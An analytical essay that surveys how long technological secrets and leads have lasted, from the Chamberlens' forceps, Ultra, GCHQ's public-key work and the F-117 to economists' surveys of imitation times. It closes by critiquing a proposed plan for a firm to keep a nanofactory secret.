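In an early example, the Englishman Henry Wickham shipped about 70,000 rubber tree seeds from Brazil to London in 1876. Gardeners at Kew got fewer than 3,000 to germinate, and officials sent the seedlings to British colonies in Asia. The trees needed no reverse-engineering, but each one took years to grow, and planters had to learn how to tap the bark repeatedly without killing the tree. Asian plantations did not overtake Brazil's wild rubber until around 1913, about 37 years after the seeds left.

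The build time therefore falls close to zero only if the object can also copy itself quickly from materials the thief can get, and needs no special skill to run. A nanofactory might meet those conditions if its owner had left it able to copy itself. Software, including a trained AI model, already comes close to meeting them because copying a program is much easier than writing it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi observe.

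## Secrets that lasted for years or decades

When rivals can copy a technology as easily as software, its owner's lead depends on keeping them from getting hold of it at all. A family of surgeons in seventeenth-century London had a tool that any good metalworker could have copied, and they kept it secret for at least about sixty years, probably longer.

### The Chamberlens' forceps

Obstetric forceps are a pair of curved metal blades that fit around a baby's head so that the attendant can pull when labour is stuck. Before the forceps, surgeons had hooks for such births, but those could only remove a dead child. Historians usually credit the forceps to Peter Chamberlen the Elder, who died in 1631. His family also had the vectis, a single blade that did a similar job.

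*Childbirth's hidden revolution* (Banoub, Hill and Bonello, 2025) describes the family's precautions. Assistants brought in a large carved box, the relatives had to leave the room, the patient wore a blindfold, and bells and singing covered the noise. Some of these details may be exaggerated, but the precautions didn't need to be elaborate because the only outsider near the instrument was a woman in labour.

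The Chamberlens kept their instrument's design secret, but not its existence. In 1673, according to Jenkins (2019), they announced a secret way to deliver babies who were in the right position but could not get through. Other surgeons therefore knew roughly what the device did, as spectacle-makers did with the telescope, but decades passed before anyone else produced the instrument.

A failed demonstration may be one reason the secret lasted. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris to sell it. François Mauriceau, the leading French obstetrician, asked him to deliver a woman with a severely deformed pelvis, and both she and the child died. A French surgeon who heard about this had little reason to copy the method. There were also few potential inventors. Phillips (1935) explains in *Men-Midwives of the past* that families usually called a man only when a birth had gone badly wrong, so few people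 with surgical tools had much chance to experiment.

The family kept trying to profit from the secret. Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* describes a petition in their papers hinting that they would disclose it if the House of Commons paid. In the 1690s Hugh sold a group of Dutch surgeons the forceps, the vectis or one blade of the forceps; accounts disagree about which. The buyers went on selling their own secret until about 1750. By the early 1730s practitioners in England, France and the Dutch Republic had instruments of this kind, and most would not say where they had got them. Edmund Chapman, an English surgeon, published the first account of the forceps in 1733 (Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*).

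If Peter Chamberlen the Elder did invent the obstetric forceps, his family had them to itself for more than 60 years, and the public had no description of them for more than 100. Many women and babies presumably died in that time because their surgeons had only hooks.

### Enigma

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German military messages enciphered on the Enigma machine and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. About 12,000 people worked there, according to British Heritage's *Top-Secret ULTRA* (2000), yet most of the public learned of Ultra only in 1974, when a former air force officer, Frederick Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*.

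By Grimes's formula, 12,000 people have a 75% chance of exposing a secret within the 29 years after the war, using his lowest estimate of how often insiders talk. With his highest estimate, exposure is practically certain. But the formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, while the Bletchley staff had worked under the same rules and had much the same reasons to keep quiet. According to The Register (2015), most of them, including husbands and wives who had met there, also did not know what their colleagues in other huts had done, so they had little to tell.

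*Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) shows that the government also worked hard to protect the secret. In July 1945 Britain's intelligence chiefs decided that nobody should ever disclose it. Officials gave selected historians access to Ultra on condition that they left it out of their books. Officials also screened the memoirs of generals and ministers, including Winston Churchill's. One naval officer's book came out in 1968 with asterisks where he had mentioned Ultra.

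The officials did not expect the secret to last long. They thought any intelligent historian who compared the German general Rommel's moves in the desert with the British responses would see that the British had reacted too quickly to be relying on spies, but independent historians missed this. Hardly anyone noticed a book published in Warsaw in 1967 that described the breaking of Enigma.

Aldrich gives several reasons why the government stopped resisting. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside British intelligence, had published memoirs in 1968 that made the service look foolish, and some officials wanted to publicize a success to counter them. A journalist was close to publishing the story anyway. The secret was also losing its value. Some governments, especially in Africa, kept using Enigma and similar machines after the war while Britain and America read their messages, but by the 1970s the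 machines were wearing out.

Britain kept Ultra secret from Germany, which never realised how much of its traffic the British were reading, but not from the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, who had told Moscow about the British bomb research in 1941, worked at Bletchley from 1942 and passed on decrypted German messages. Moscow therefore knew of Ultra roughly 30 years before the British public did.

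Bletchley also had Colossus, an electronic computer that started work there early in 1944 and helped break a different German cipher. According to *Ultra revelations*, nobody described it publicly in any detail until 1976. It had stopped giving Britain a lead in computing long before then, because American engineers unveiled their own electronic computer, ENIAC, in February 1946.

### Public-key cryptography

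Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies spent a great deal on delivering keys safely. James Ellis, a cryptographer at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, assumed like everyone else that sharing a key was unavoidable. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report on a way to secure telephone calls. The person receiving the call would add noise to the line, so that an eavesdropper heard only the noise. The receiver knew exactly what the noise was and could subtract it, so the caller needed no key.

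In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether ordinary coded messages could work the same way, and proving within minutes that they could. But his proof, written up in January 1970, used tables of numbers far too large for anyone to make. GCHQ's mathematicians looked for a practical version for three years. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had been there for about six weeks, found one in half an hour, according to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999).

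In Cocks's method, the recipient picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and sends out only their product. With the primes 3 and 5, the product is 15. To send the message "2", the sender multiplies fifteen 2s together to get 32,768, divides by 15 and transmits the remainder, 8. The recipient then uses the secret primes to do two calculations. 8 × 8 × 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 that fits both is 2, the original message. An eavesdropper who knows only the product has to find the primes first, which is easy for 15 but extremely hard if the primes are large enough.

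Academics in America soon reached the same results without help from GCHQ. Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle developed the general idea in California. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then found essentially the same method as Cocks, now known as RSA.

| Idea | Written up at GCHQ | Published by academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
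| Coded messages need no shared secret key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method using two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| A way for two people to create a shared key over an open line | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is an underestimate because Malcolm Williamson, the GCHQ mathematician who found that method, thought of it well before he wrote it up.

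GCHQ admitted all this only in December 1997. Cocks's method was an official secret for 24 years, but GCHQ alone had it for only the first three years and four months, before independent invention ended its lead. For the remaining 20 years and more, the agency was hiding only the fact that it had been first.

Even three years and four months is generous, because GCHQ had no working system. Cocks said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency had considered building one but rightly decided it was too expensive. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) estimated that a small computer of the time would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, and admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory.

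Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ never understood public-key encryption, which it had invented. He is right that the agency missed digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, but wrong that it did not see the invention as a way to avoid delivering keys, since Ellis started from that problem. Secrecy also kept the agency from applying for patents. Williamson wanted to disclose the work to block an American patent application in 1976, but his managers refused. Twenty years later, a buyer paid $200 million for the company that sold RSA products.

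The secret had leaked a little by then. GCHQ had told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), and a rumour reached Diffie, who travelled to England in 1982 to ask Ellis about it. Ellis would say only that "you people did much more with it than we did". Managers considered publishing in 1984 but dropped the idea during a row over a retired intelligence officer's memoirs. They finally agreed to make the work public because Cocks was due to speak at a conference, where he would have had to lie if someone asked whether he had invented RSA. Ellis died a few weeks before the talk.

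### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM and the NSA kept a different cryptographic secret for longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages from cash machines. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole cipher, including eight tables that each turn six bits into four, but didn't explain why the numbers in the tables were chosen. Many people suspected the tables hid a deliberate weakness.

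Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave the real reason 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He explains that by 1974 the team knew a powerful way to attack ciphers, which others later named differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. Because the cipher combines both with the same key bits, the key cancels out when the attacker compares them, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

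The tables then make some output differences more likely than others. For a given difference between inputs, each table has 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would give each output difference two pairs. In one DES table, eight of the 32 pairs produce the same output difference. By following these uneven odds through the cipher's 16 rounds, an attacker can eventually work out the key. The IBM team chose tables in which no output difference came from more than eight pairs, and arranged the rest of the cipher so that any difference would spread to many tables. As a result, an attacker would need the machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice.

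The IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, by 1974. After talking to the NSA, the team decided not to publish it, because it would also work on many other ciphers and America would lose an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith names ten developers, and several consultants and an unknown number of people at the NSA were also involved. A Dutch cryptographer publicly used some of the same ideas in 1988. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the method that year, and it was in print by 1990, so academics were 14 to 16 years behind IBM.

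Researchers were that far behind even though anyone could study the finished cipher. Some even worked out several of the design rules from the published tables, but the rules were much less useful to someone who didn't know which attack they were meant to stop. It is much harder to say how far behind foreign governments were, since a Soviet codebreaker who found the technique would also have kept it secret.

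### The F-117

The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, was very hard to track because its flat panels reflected radar away from the station that sent it. Lockheed began developing it in November 1978 and it first flew in June 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-117 Nighthawk*. MiGFlug's *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk* reports that crews flew it only at night from a remote base in Nevada, where the Air Force kept ordinary A-7 attack aircraft to explain the presence of the pilots and their flying hours. Many families knew only that their relatives worked on something secret in the desert.

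Thousands of people must have been involved in building and operating the F-117, and Americans had a good idea that it existed but did not know what it looked like. The American defence secretary had announced in 1980 that the country could make aircraft much harder for radar to detect. In 1986 a model company sold a plastic kit of a supposed stealth fighter, with smooth curves quite unlike the real one. The Air Force ended the secret itself by releasing a photograph, after which it could fly the aircraft by day.

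The United States kept its lead in stealth aircraft after the F-117 became public. Russia and China first flew stealth fighters in 2010 and 2011, almost 30 years after the F-117's first flight and more than 20 years after the US government released a photograph of it. The collapse of the Soviet Union explains some of that delay, and the difficulty of building such aircraft explains much of the rest.

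### Why these secrets lasted

The time a secret stayed out of public view is a poor guide to how long its owner stayed ahead.

| Secret | Who knew | Hidden from the public | Time before a rival had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forceps | One family, later some Dutch buyers | Over 100 years | Probably over 60 years |
| Breaking of Enigma | About 12,000 people at Bletchley alone | 34 years | About 2 years for the Soviet Union |
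| Cocks's method | Some GCHQ staff, later allies | 24 years | 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | A small IBM team and the NSA | About 16 years | 14–16 years for academics |
| F-117 | Probably thousands | 7 years | Almost 30 years |

Four of the five owners could use their secret without revealing it, and GCHQ didn't use its secret at all. Someone who received a coded bank message could not tell why the cipher was strong, nor could a German officer tell that the British had read his orders. Ultra was the most exposed, because every successful ambush was a clue that the British were reading German messages. According to the Open University, the British therefore gave the intelligence only to the highest commanders on each front.

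The owners could all benefit from their secrets without selling them. The Chamberlens charged for delivering babies, and IBM could sell DES equipment without explaining the tables. Once Hugh Chamberlen sold an instrument, he had to rely on the buyers' discretion as well as his family's. The Wright brothers, by contrast, wanted to sell aeroplanes, so they could not keep them hidden for ever.

It helped the Chamberlens and IBM that few people knew their secrets, but thousands of people can keep a secret, as they did at Bletchley, if each knows little and believes there is a good reason for silence. Neither approach protects a secret from outsiders who are looking for the same thing. Ellis wrote that before he read the Bell report there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible", and GCHQ's secret was safe as long as outsiders thought so too. By the mid-1970s businesses were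 starting to send valuable data between computers, and a few academics had begun to look for what became public-key cryptography, which they found within a few years.

### The secrets missing from the list

Five famous cases are a poor sample of all secrets. Suppose 1,000 secret projects start in the same year. Within ten years 800 of them leak, another 150 come out over the following decades, and 50 never do. A historian who looks after ten years will find only the 800 that leaked and may conclude that no secret lasts a decade, although 200 of the projects stayed secret that long. Fifty years later, a writer picks the five most surprising of the 150 late ones for a book, and its readers may conclude that secrets often last for decades. These numbers are invented, but both mistakes are easy to make with real cases.

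Some of these secrets were nearly lost. Charles Babbage, the English computing pioneer, broke a famous cipher in the 1850s. Nobody revealed this in his lifetime, and Friedrich Kasiski, a Prussian officer, got the credit. Singh says Babbage's work was useful to British forces in the Crimean War. Nobody could be sure what the Chamberlens' secret had been until 1813, when the occupants of the family's old house in Essex found the instruments in a hidden space. In 1998 Schneier still could not say whether the NSA had invented public-key cryptography before GCHQ told the agency about it, as some people at the NSA had claimed.

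Ultra seems to have been unusual, since other secrets from the same war came out sooner. The American government revealed in 1946 that it had broken Japan's diplomatic codes. Veterans of the Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's wartime sabotage organisation, began publishing their stories as soon as the war ended, despite official disapproval, and so did veterans of the resistance groups it had helped. SOE had worked with many foreigners whom Britain could not silence, and its sabotage was much harder to hide than codebreaking.

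Governments also choose which old secrets to release. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal their work only once further secrecy would bring no benefit. GCHQ's and IBM's methods both became public after academics had found them independently, so only leads that have already ended can be measured. If GCHQ found another method in 1973 that no outsider has matched, its lead is now more than 50 years, but it can't appear in a list of known cases.

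## How long leads have lasted, in surveys and counts

Economists have surveyed firms about their everyday products because famous secrets are a poor guide to ordinary ones. The surveys give rough figures for how soon rivals learn about a new product and how long they then need to copy it.

### When rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). The firms reported that rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something, and learned within about a year, in detail, what a new product or process was and how it worked.

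The first period starts when the firm decides to go ahead, and the second when it finishes development. If development takes three years, rivals hear about the project at least 18 months before there is a working product. They can't yet be sure it will succeed, but they can start their own research.

Industries differed little. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports that the typical firm in all but one of Mansfield's ten industries said rivals understood a new product within six to twelve months.

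A firm can report only the leaks it knows about. Victor Lee's employer, for example, would have answered a survey wrongly for eight years because it didn't know he was leaking its secrets. Undetected leaks make leak times look too long, although a nervous manager may make them look too short by assuming that rivals know more than they do.

Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, used similar questions from a 2014 survey of small and medium-sized firms in Flanders, the northern part of Belgium. Of 423 firms that did research, 65% said that important research decisions had leaked to competitors, and 46% said that somebody had imitated their products or processes in the previous ten years. Some of them also estimated how long it took:

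| | Under 6 months | 6–12 months | 12–18 months | 18 months or more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until research decisions leaked (82 firms) | 10% | 32% | 28% | 30% | 14.9 months |
| From launch until imitation (97 firms) | 11% | 14% | 31% | 43% | 19.0 months |

The average leak time in the Flemish survey is close to Mansfield's, although one might expect the internet to have shortened it. But the two surveys covered very different firms, and the Flemish figures are uncertain. In trial interviews, firms found the question about leak times hard to answer, and fewer than a third of those that reported a leak gave a time.

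The averages also leave out every firm that had kept its secret. About a third of the firms reported no leak, and more than half reported no imitation. Fifteen months is therefore the average only for secrets that leaked, so the average for all secrets must be longer.

### How long a copy takes

In an earlier study, Mansfield and two colleagues collected figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. They compared how long each innovator took to get from the start of applied research to the product's launch with how long an imitator took to complete the same steps. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitators took about 70% as long on average and spent about 65% as much.

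Individual products varied widely around the average. For about half of them, the imitator needed either less than 40% or more than 100% of the innovator's time. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, though the imitations were no better. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked. The Soviet copy of the B-29 took 23 months to Boeing's 25, a ratio within the range of this sample.

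Fourteen of the 48 products had no imitator yet, so the researchers used the innovator's estimates for those. All the imitation was legal, and the imitator often had to work out the design for itself, so a rival with stolen drawings might be quicker.

Levin and his colleagues covered far more industries. They sent questionnaires to research executives at American manufacturers and received 650 replies from 130 industries. One question was how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table shows how many industries gave each answer, using the median reply in each:

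| Type of innovation | Under 1 year | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | Over 5 years, or not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 4 | 1 |
| Typical process, unpatented | 74 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| Major product, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 12 | 3 |
| Major process, unpatented | 22 | 84 | 17 | 6 |
| Major product, patented | 8 | 64 | 40 | 17 |
| Major process, patented | 4 | 72 | 37 | 16 |

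The unpatented rows are the better guide for a maker that relies on secrecy, because a rival copying a patented product may need extra time to find a legal way around the patent. In most industries, executives thought copying a major unpatented innovation would take one to three years. They most often estimated the cost at 51–75% of the innovator's research and development spending.

Processes took only slightly longer to duplicate than products, even though a company can keep a process out of sight inside its factory. Differences between industries were larger. Guided missiles and some kinds of industrial machinery were expensive to copy even without effective patents, presumably because they were so complex.

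The executives also estimated how many firms could copy a major innovation. The most common answer was three to five, and there were only two industries where they thought no firm could. A firm may therefore need to keep its secret from only a handful of competitors.

These answers are opinions about what usually happens in an industry, and executives in the same industry often disagreed. About 58% of the people or units the researchers tried to reach did not reply. The sample also left out firms that weren't publicly traded, so it had few start-ups.

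### What managers think secrecy is worth

The same executives rated several ways of protecting an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Their average ratings were:

| | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Being first | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Secrecy protected processes better than products because a firm wants customers to see its new product, and any competitor can buy one. Good sales and service scored 5.6, the highest rating of any protection for products.

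Executives also rated how effective different ways of learning about a rival's technology were. Doing one's own research scored highest, at 5.0 for products and 4.8 for processes. Reverse engineering scored 4.8 for products but only 4.1 for processes. Hiring the rival's researchers scored about 4, and talking to its employees scored 3.6. If the executives were right, a firm that stopped every employee from talking would still be exposed to the most effective method, its rivals' own research.

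In a comment published with the paper, the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out that one person's 5 might be another's 4 or 6. He also found that ratings of secrecy hardly varied between industries, so they are little use for identifying where secrecy works best. He thought that having a long lead or keeping a secret was a way of succeeding rather than a property of an industry, so executives may agree that a long lead is valuable without knowing how to get one.

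To make the answers easier to interpret, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked managers of American industrial laboratories in 1994 for what percentage of their innovations each form of protection had been effective in the previous three years. They analysed 1,165 replies in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). Secrecy and being first were each effective for just over half of new products, and secrecy was clearly the best protection for new processes.

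Secrecy seems to have become much more important since the earlier survey in 1983. Among large firms in the 33 industries that both surveys covered, secrecy was one of the top two ways of protecting products in no industry in 1983, but in 24 industries by 1994. For processes, the number rose from 12 to 31.

Cohen and colleagues did not know why. The two surveys used different scales and slightly different lists of options, which could explain some of the change. But the 236 firms in a separate 1995 survey, which used a scale more like the original one, also ranked secrecy well above patents for products.

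Neither survey's answers show how long secrecy delayed rivals. Secrecy could be "effective" whether it delayed a rival by ten years or by ten weeks in a market where ten weeks was enough. The percentages also count every innovation equally, even though, as Cohen and colleagues note, a firm might protect only a tenth of its innovations and still protect 90% of their value.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

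During the Second World War, the American government kept thousands of inventions secret, and released most of them on a single day soon after the war ended. This let the economist Daniel Gross measure the effects of secrecy without relying on managers' opinions.

From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defence. It issued about 11,200 such orders, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor who disobeyed could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office cancelled most of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945 but kept the atomic patents secret.

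Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, compares inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods. A simple comparison of secret and public patents would have been misleading, because officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret. Over the long run, later patents cited the secret ones nearly two-thirds more often than others of the same type and year. Most of the secrecy orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could be secret for about five years, but one from the summer of 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy slows the spread of ideas, the early inventions should have done worse. As a check, Gross looked at patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not make secret, and found no such difference between early and late ones.

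Among firms that weren't doing war research for the government, a secret patent filed in 1945 was 15% more likely to be cited than one filed in 1940. It also reached half of its total citations two years sooner.

American patents did not list earlier patents systematically until 1947, so Gross also traced words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents, measuring how much of their use over 30 years had occurred by a given time. By this measure, words from secret patents took more than 20 years to catch up with words from public ones. In the catalogues of the chemical company DuPont, words from secret patents were less common during the war and just after it, but the gap had closed by 1949. The products evidently reached the market well before the ideas finished spreading.

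Secrecy orders may have prevented some later inventions. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that firms with many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and that the shift lasted until at least 1960. In the fields with the most secrecy orders, the share of patents from newcomers fell by nearly 10% after the war and took almost a decade to recover. It is impossible to count inventions that were never made, and some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents.

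The secrecy orders mostly kept the technology out of print. In a huge collection of digitised books, words from secret patents became more common only after the war. But this doesn't show what foreign governments knew. The Soviet Union, for example, had a description of the plutonium bomb long before one appeared in any book. Most of the inventors whom the orders held back were probably American, so the two-year delay in citations shouldn't be counted as two extra years of lead over an enemy.

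Ideas spread slowly even without secrecy orders. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas take to travel between American companies, and found that the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are much longer than Mansfield's one year because a firm may understand a rival's invention long before it produces something of its own that cites it.

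### Bostrom's table of races

Surveys of manufacturers say little about technologies that could upset a balance of power. In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom lists six strategically significant technologies and the year in which each of several countries achieved them. These are the first two countries in each case:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
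| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Launching a satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Launching a person into space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

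The median lag is one year and the average is two. But Bostrom chose the entries, and they are all from the Cold War, with the same two countries in first and second place. They also aren't independent, because versions of one Soviet rocket served as an intercontinental missile, launched the first satellite and carried the first person into orbit.

A list of races also tends to leave out technologies that only one country had for a long time. Stealth aircraft would add a lag of 29 years, from the F-117's first flight to Russia's first stealth fighter. Including them would raise the average from two years to almost six but leave the median at one. The crewed Moon landing of 1969 would be even harder to include, because no other country has landed people there.

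The lags also depend on what counts as the same achievement. Alan Shepard went into space three weeks after Yuri Gagarin, but unlike Gagarin he did not orbit the Earth. The first American to do that was John Glenn, ten months after Gagarin. The Soviet fusion bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission and was not the two-stage kind that the Americans had tested in 1952. The Soviets tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans. However, the American device was the size of a small building, and no aeroplane could have carried it.

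Which country led in intercontinental missiles depends on the milestone counted. Bostrom's dates put the United States a year ahead, but the Soviet Union flew such a missile in August 1957, 15 months before an American one covered its full range. The lag for missiles with several warheads is more reliable, since it is five years whether one counts first tests or first deployments.

Even the best-measured lag doesn't show how well anyone kept a secret. The Soviet and American governments had both announced plans in 1955 to launch satellites, and both were already building large rockets. Perfect Soviet security would hardly have delayed the American satellite, just as perfect security gained nothing for the battery firm whose rival was eight months behind.

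### Ranges for leak time and build time

For comparison, the last row below gives the two Soviet copies, the plutonium bomb and the B-29.

| | Leak time | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical industrial product, unpatented | About 6–18 months | 6 months to 3 years |
| Major industrial innovation, unpatented | Probably similar | 1–3 years in most industries |
| The two Soviet copies | From −1 to 22 months | About 3–4 years |

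Adding the two columns gives a lead of roughly one to four and a half years for a typical industrial product. The upper end is probably too high, because rivals often begin work before they know the details, and some of Levin's executives may have included the time needed to learn those details in their answers. The Flemish average of 19 months from launch to imitation is near the bottom of the range. But many products go much longer without being copied. In Mansfield's sample, 40% of the successful patented products still had no imitator after four years.

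These surveys and counts don't show how long a lead typically lasts for breakthroughs. Levin and colleagues asked about "major" innovations, but only by the standards of each industry, and their industries included concrete and roasted coffee. Their counts give a major innovation in coffee the same weight as one in semiconductors.

It's unclear whether leads in breakthroughs should be longer or shorter than in ordinary products. Owners guard breakthroughs more carefully, and copying one may require new factories and scarce skills. But rivals also try much harder to copy them. An early study by Mansfield found that firms copied the more profitable innovations sooner, and Stalin spared no expense on the atomic bomb.

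Known leads in important technologies range from a few weeks for the telescope to probably more than 60 years for the forceps. An average would depend mainly on how many very long leads it included. The rival's starting point explains more of the variation. The short lags in Bostrom's table come from races in which both countries already had large programmes. In contrast, the Soviet Union had to build most of a nuclear industry after 1945, and few surgeons could have invented the forceps.

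## A firm that has an assembler

Past leads have varied so much that anyone planning for the first assembler has to assume how long its lead will last. *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), the most detailed plan for a company that owns one, assumes that competitors would need "a few years" to catch up. It calls such a gap historically typical but gives no examples or calculation. That estimate is close to what American executives told Levin and his colleagues about ordinary industrial products, but those products, unlike an assembler, can't make copies of themselves.

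The author was Michael Vassar, according to his biography at the Lifeboat Foundation. He belonged to a task force of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American non-profit. He expected a company to build the first nanofactory, because companies had produced nearly all the important new technologies of recent decades. He wanted the company to make a great deal of money while keeping the machine to itself, because he feared uncontrolled nanofactories would lead to arms races, terrorism and dangerous AI. He assumed all this would happen within 20 years, a period that ended in 2026 without a nanofactory.

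### Hiding the factory behind ordinary products

The firm would start by selling products that a slightly better conventional factory might have made, such as gem-quality diamonds, cheap carbon nanotubes (tiny, very strong tubes of carbon) and computers modestly faster than others at the same price. This should work fairly well against reverse engineering, because examining a diamond reveals much less about how it was made than examining a telescope does. It would be less effective at hiding that the firm has something new. A gem laboratory might puzzle over a stone with neither the flaws of a natural diamond nor the growth patterns of an artificial one, and a rival manufacturer would want to know how a newcomer could sell nanotubes so cheaply.

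Meanwhile the firm would run a large public research programme to develop the nanofactory it already had. Vassar thought this would make the machine look very expensive to develop and so discourage imitators. It would also keep many of the relevant experts away from rivals. The firm would borrow to pay for the programme, even at high interest rates, because it could be certain of success. When it finally announced the nanofactory, its debts would help justify its profits, and its lenders would want it to survive.

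Such a programme would be hard to staff. Any expert who knows it is a sham is another insider who might talk. The rest would be doing real research on a generous budget, and one of them may invent a nanofactory and take the idea to a competitor. Rivals would also learn from a public programme that a well-funded company thinks a nanofactory is possible. Mansfield's firms said rivals usually took 12 to 18 months to find out such things. Lenders who learned that they had paid for research the firm had already finished might sue for fraud, and a court could then demand the firm's records.

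Vassar realised that the plan depended on most experts still thinking the goal impossible. He expected that they would, and that the firm, like the Wright brothers, would therefore face many small competitors but no large and competent effort. The firm could then use its factory fairly openly, and few people would understand what it had. If governments were already racing to build nanofactories, he saw little point in secrecy and advised the firm to sell everything it could as fast as possible. The plan therefore suits a firm whose rivals are years behind, but such a firm would have a long lead even without the plan, unless somebody stole the technology.

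The firm would make fuel next. Floating platforms would use sunlight to split seawater, combine the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make oil or gas, and power factories that built more platforms. Buyers on the world market can't tell where a barrel of oil came from, so a boycott would have little effect. But anyone with satellite photographs could count the platforms and ask which shipyard had built them. Vassar conceded that the firm could not hide platforms that multiplied quickly unless the public thought nanofactories were a fantasy.

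### Guarding the design and the machine

Vassar advised the firm not to patent the nanofactory itself. Other countries and criminals would ignore the patent, and pirates could use a copied factory to build a version that the patent did not cover. He preferred patents on products and on a few very broad ideas, such as self-replicating machines, that would reveal little about how to build one. Even a patent that a court later overturned could be valuable if it delayed a competitor for a few months. But what these patents left out might reveal something, as happened when Groves's staff removed a sentence from the Smyth report.

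Nobody in the firm would know everything needed to build a new nanofactory, in case governments interrogated employees. Yet Vassar expected the firm to employ thousands of researchers. If 3,000 people knew the whole secret for three years, Grimes's formula would give a chance of exposure between 4% and 79%, depending on which of his estimates one uses. The risk would be much lower if only a few dozen people knew it.

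A thief can copy the machine without any of these people, using only a working factory, some chemicals and the data file that describes the factory. A night guard with access to the factory and the file could therefore be as dangerous as the chief engineer. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) puts the file at between 10 gigabytes and a terabyte, which would fit on a portable disk.

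Vassar therefore wanted factories too large for anyone to steal unnoticed, a network that kept track of them, and a device in each that would destroy it by burning. A large factory would be harder to steal than the tabletop one in Phoenix's design, which takes up about half a cubic metre and weighs less than 10 kilograms without its coolant, so one person could carry it, if awkwardly. But the design also works at smaller sizes, so an employee who could run an unauthorised order on a large factory might use it to make a small one. Phoenix told Rawstern (2003), in *All About Bootstrapping*, that nanofactories would be "very easy to smuggle", because a single one could build enough others to supply a black market.

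*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposes a stronger lock. Each factory would need permission from a central computer before making anything, report any attempt to open it, and disable itself permanently if someone cut the connection. Phoenix and Treder thought engineers could make this virtually unbreakable, but it would have to work in every machine. If each factory has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being stolen in working order, a firm with 2,000 factories has an 86% chance of losing at least one within a year.

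Phoenix and Treder also disagreed with Vassar about who should have the machines. They wanted the first developer to distribute locked factories widely, because withholding them would create a black market and give others more reason to develop their own. They expected a second, independent project to be much easier than the first, in which case a rival might catch up in less time than the first developer took.

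Vassar thought it unwise for the firm to threaten a country like the United States directly, so he proposed a trap. The firm would put some of its factories in unstable countries with little respect for property and wait for one of them to seize the machines. It would then destroy the stolen factories and refuse to trade with that country, as a warning to other governments. But the self-destruct devices would have to work at the first attempt, in buildings that a hostile government controlled. If one failed, the firm would lose its lead to a government it had deliberately allowed to seize the machines.

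### How fast one factory becomes thousands

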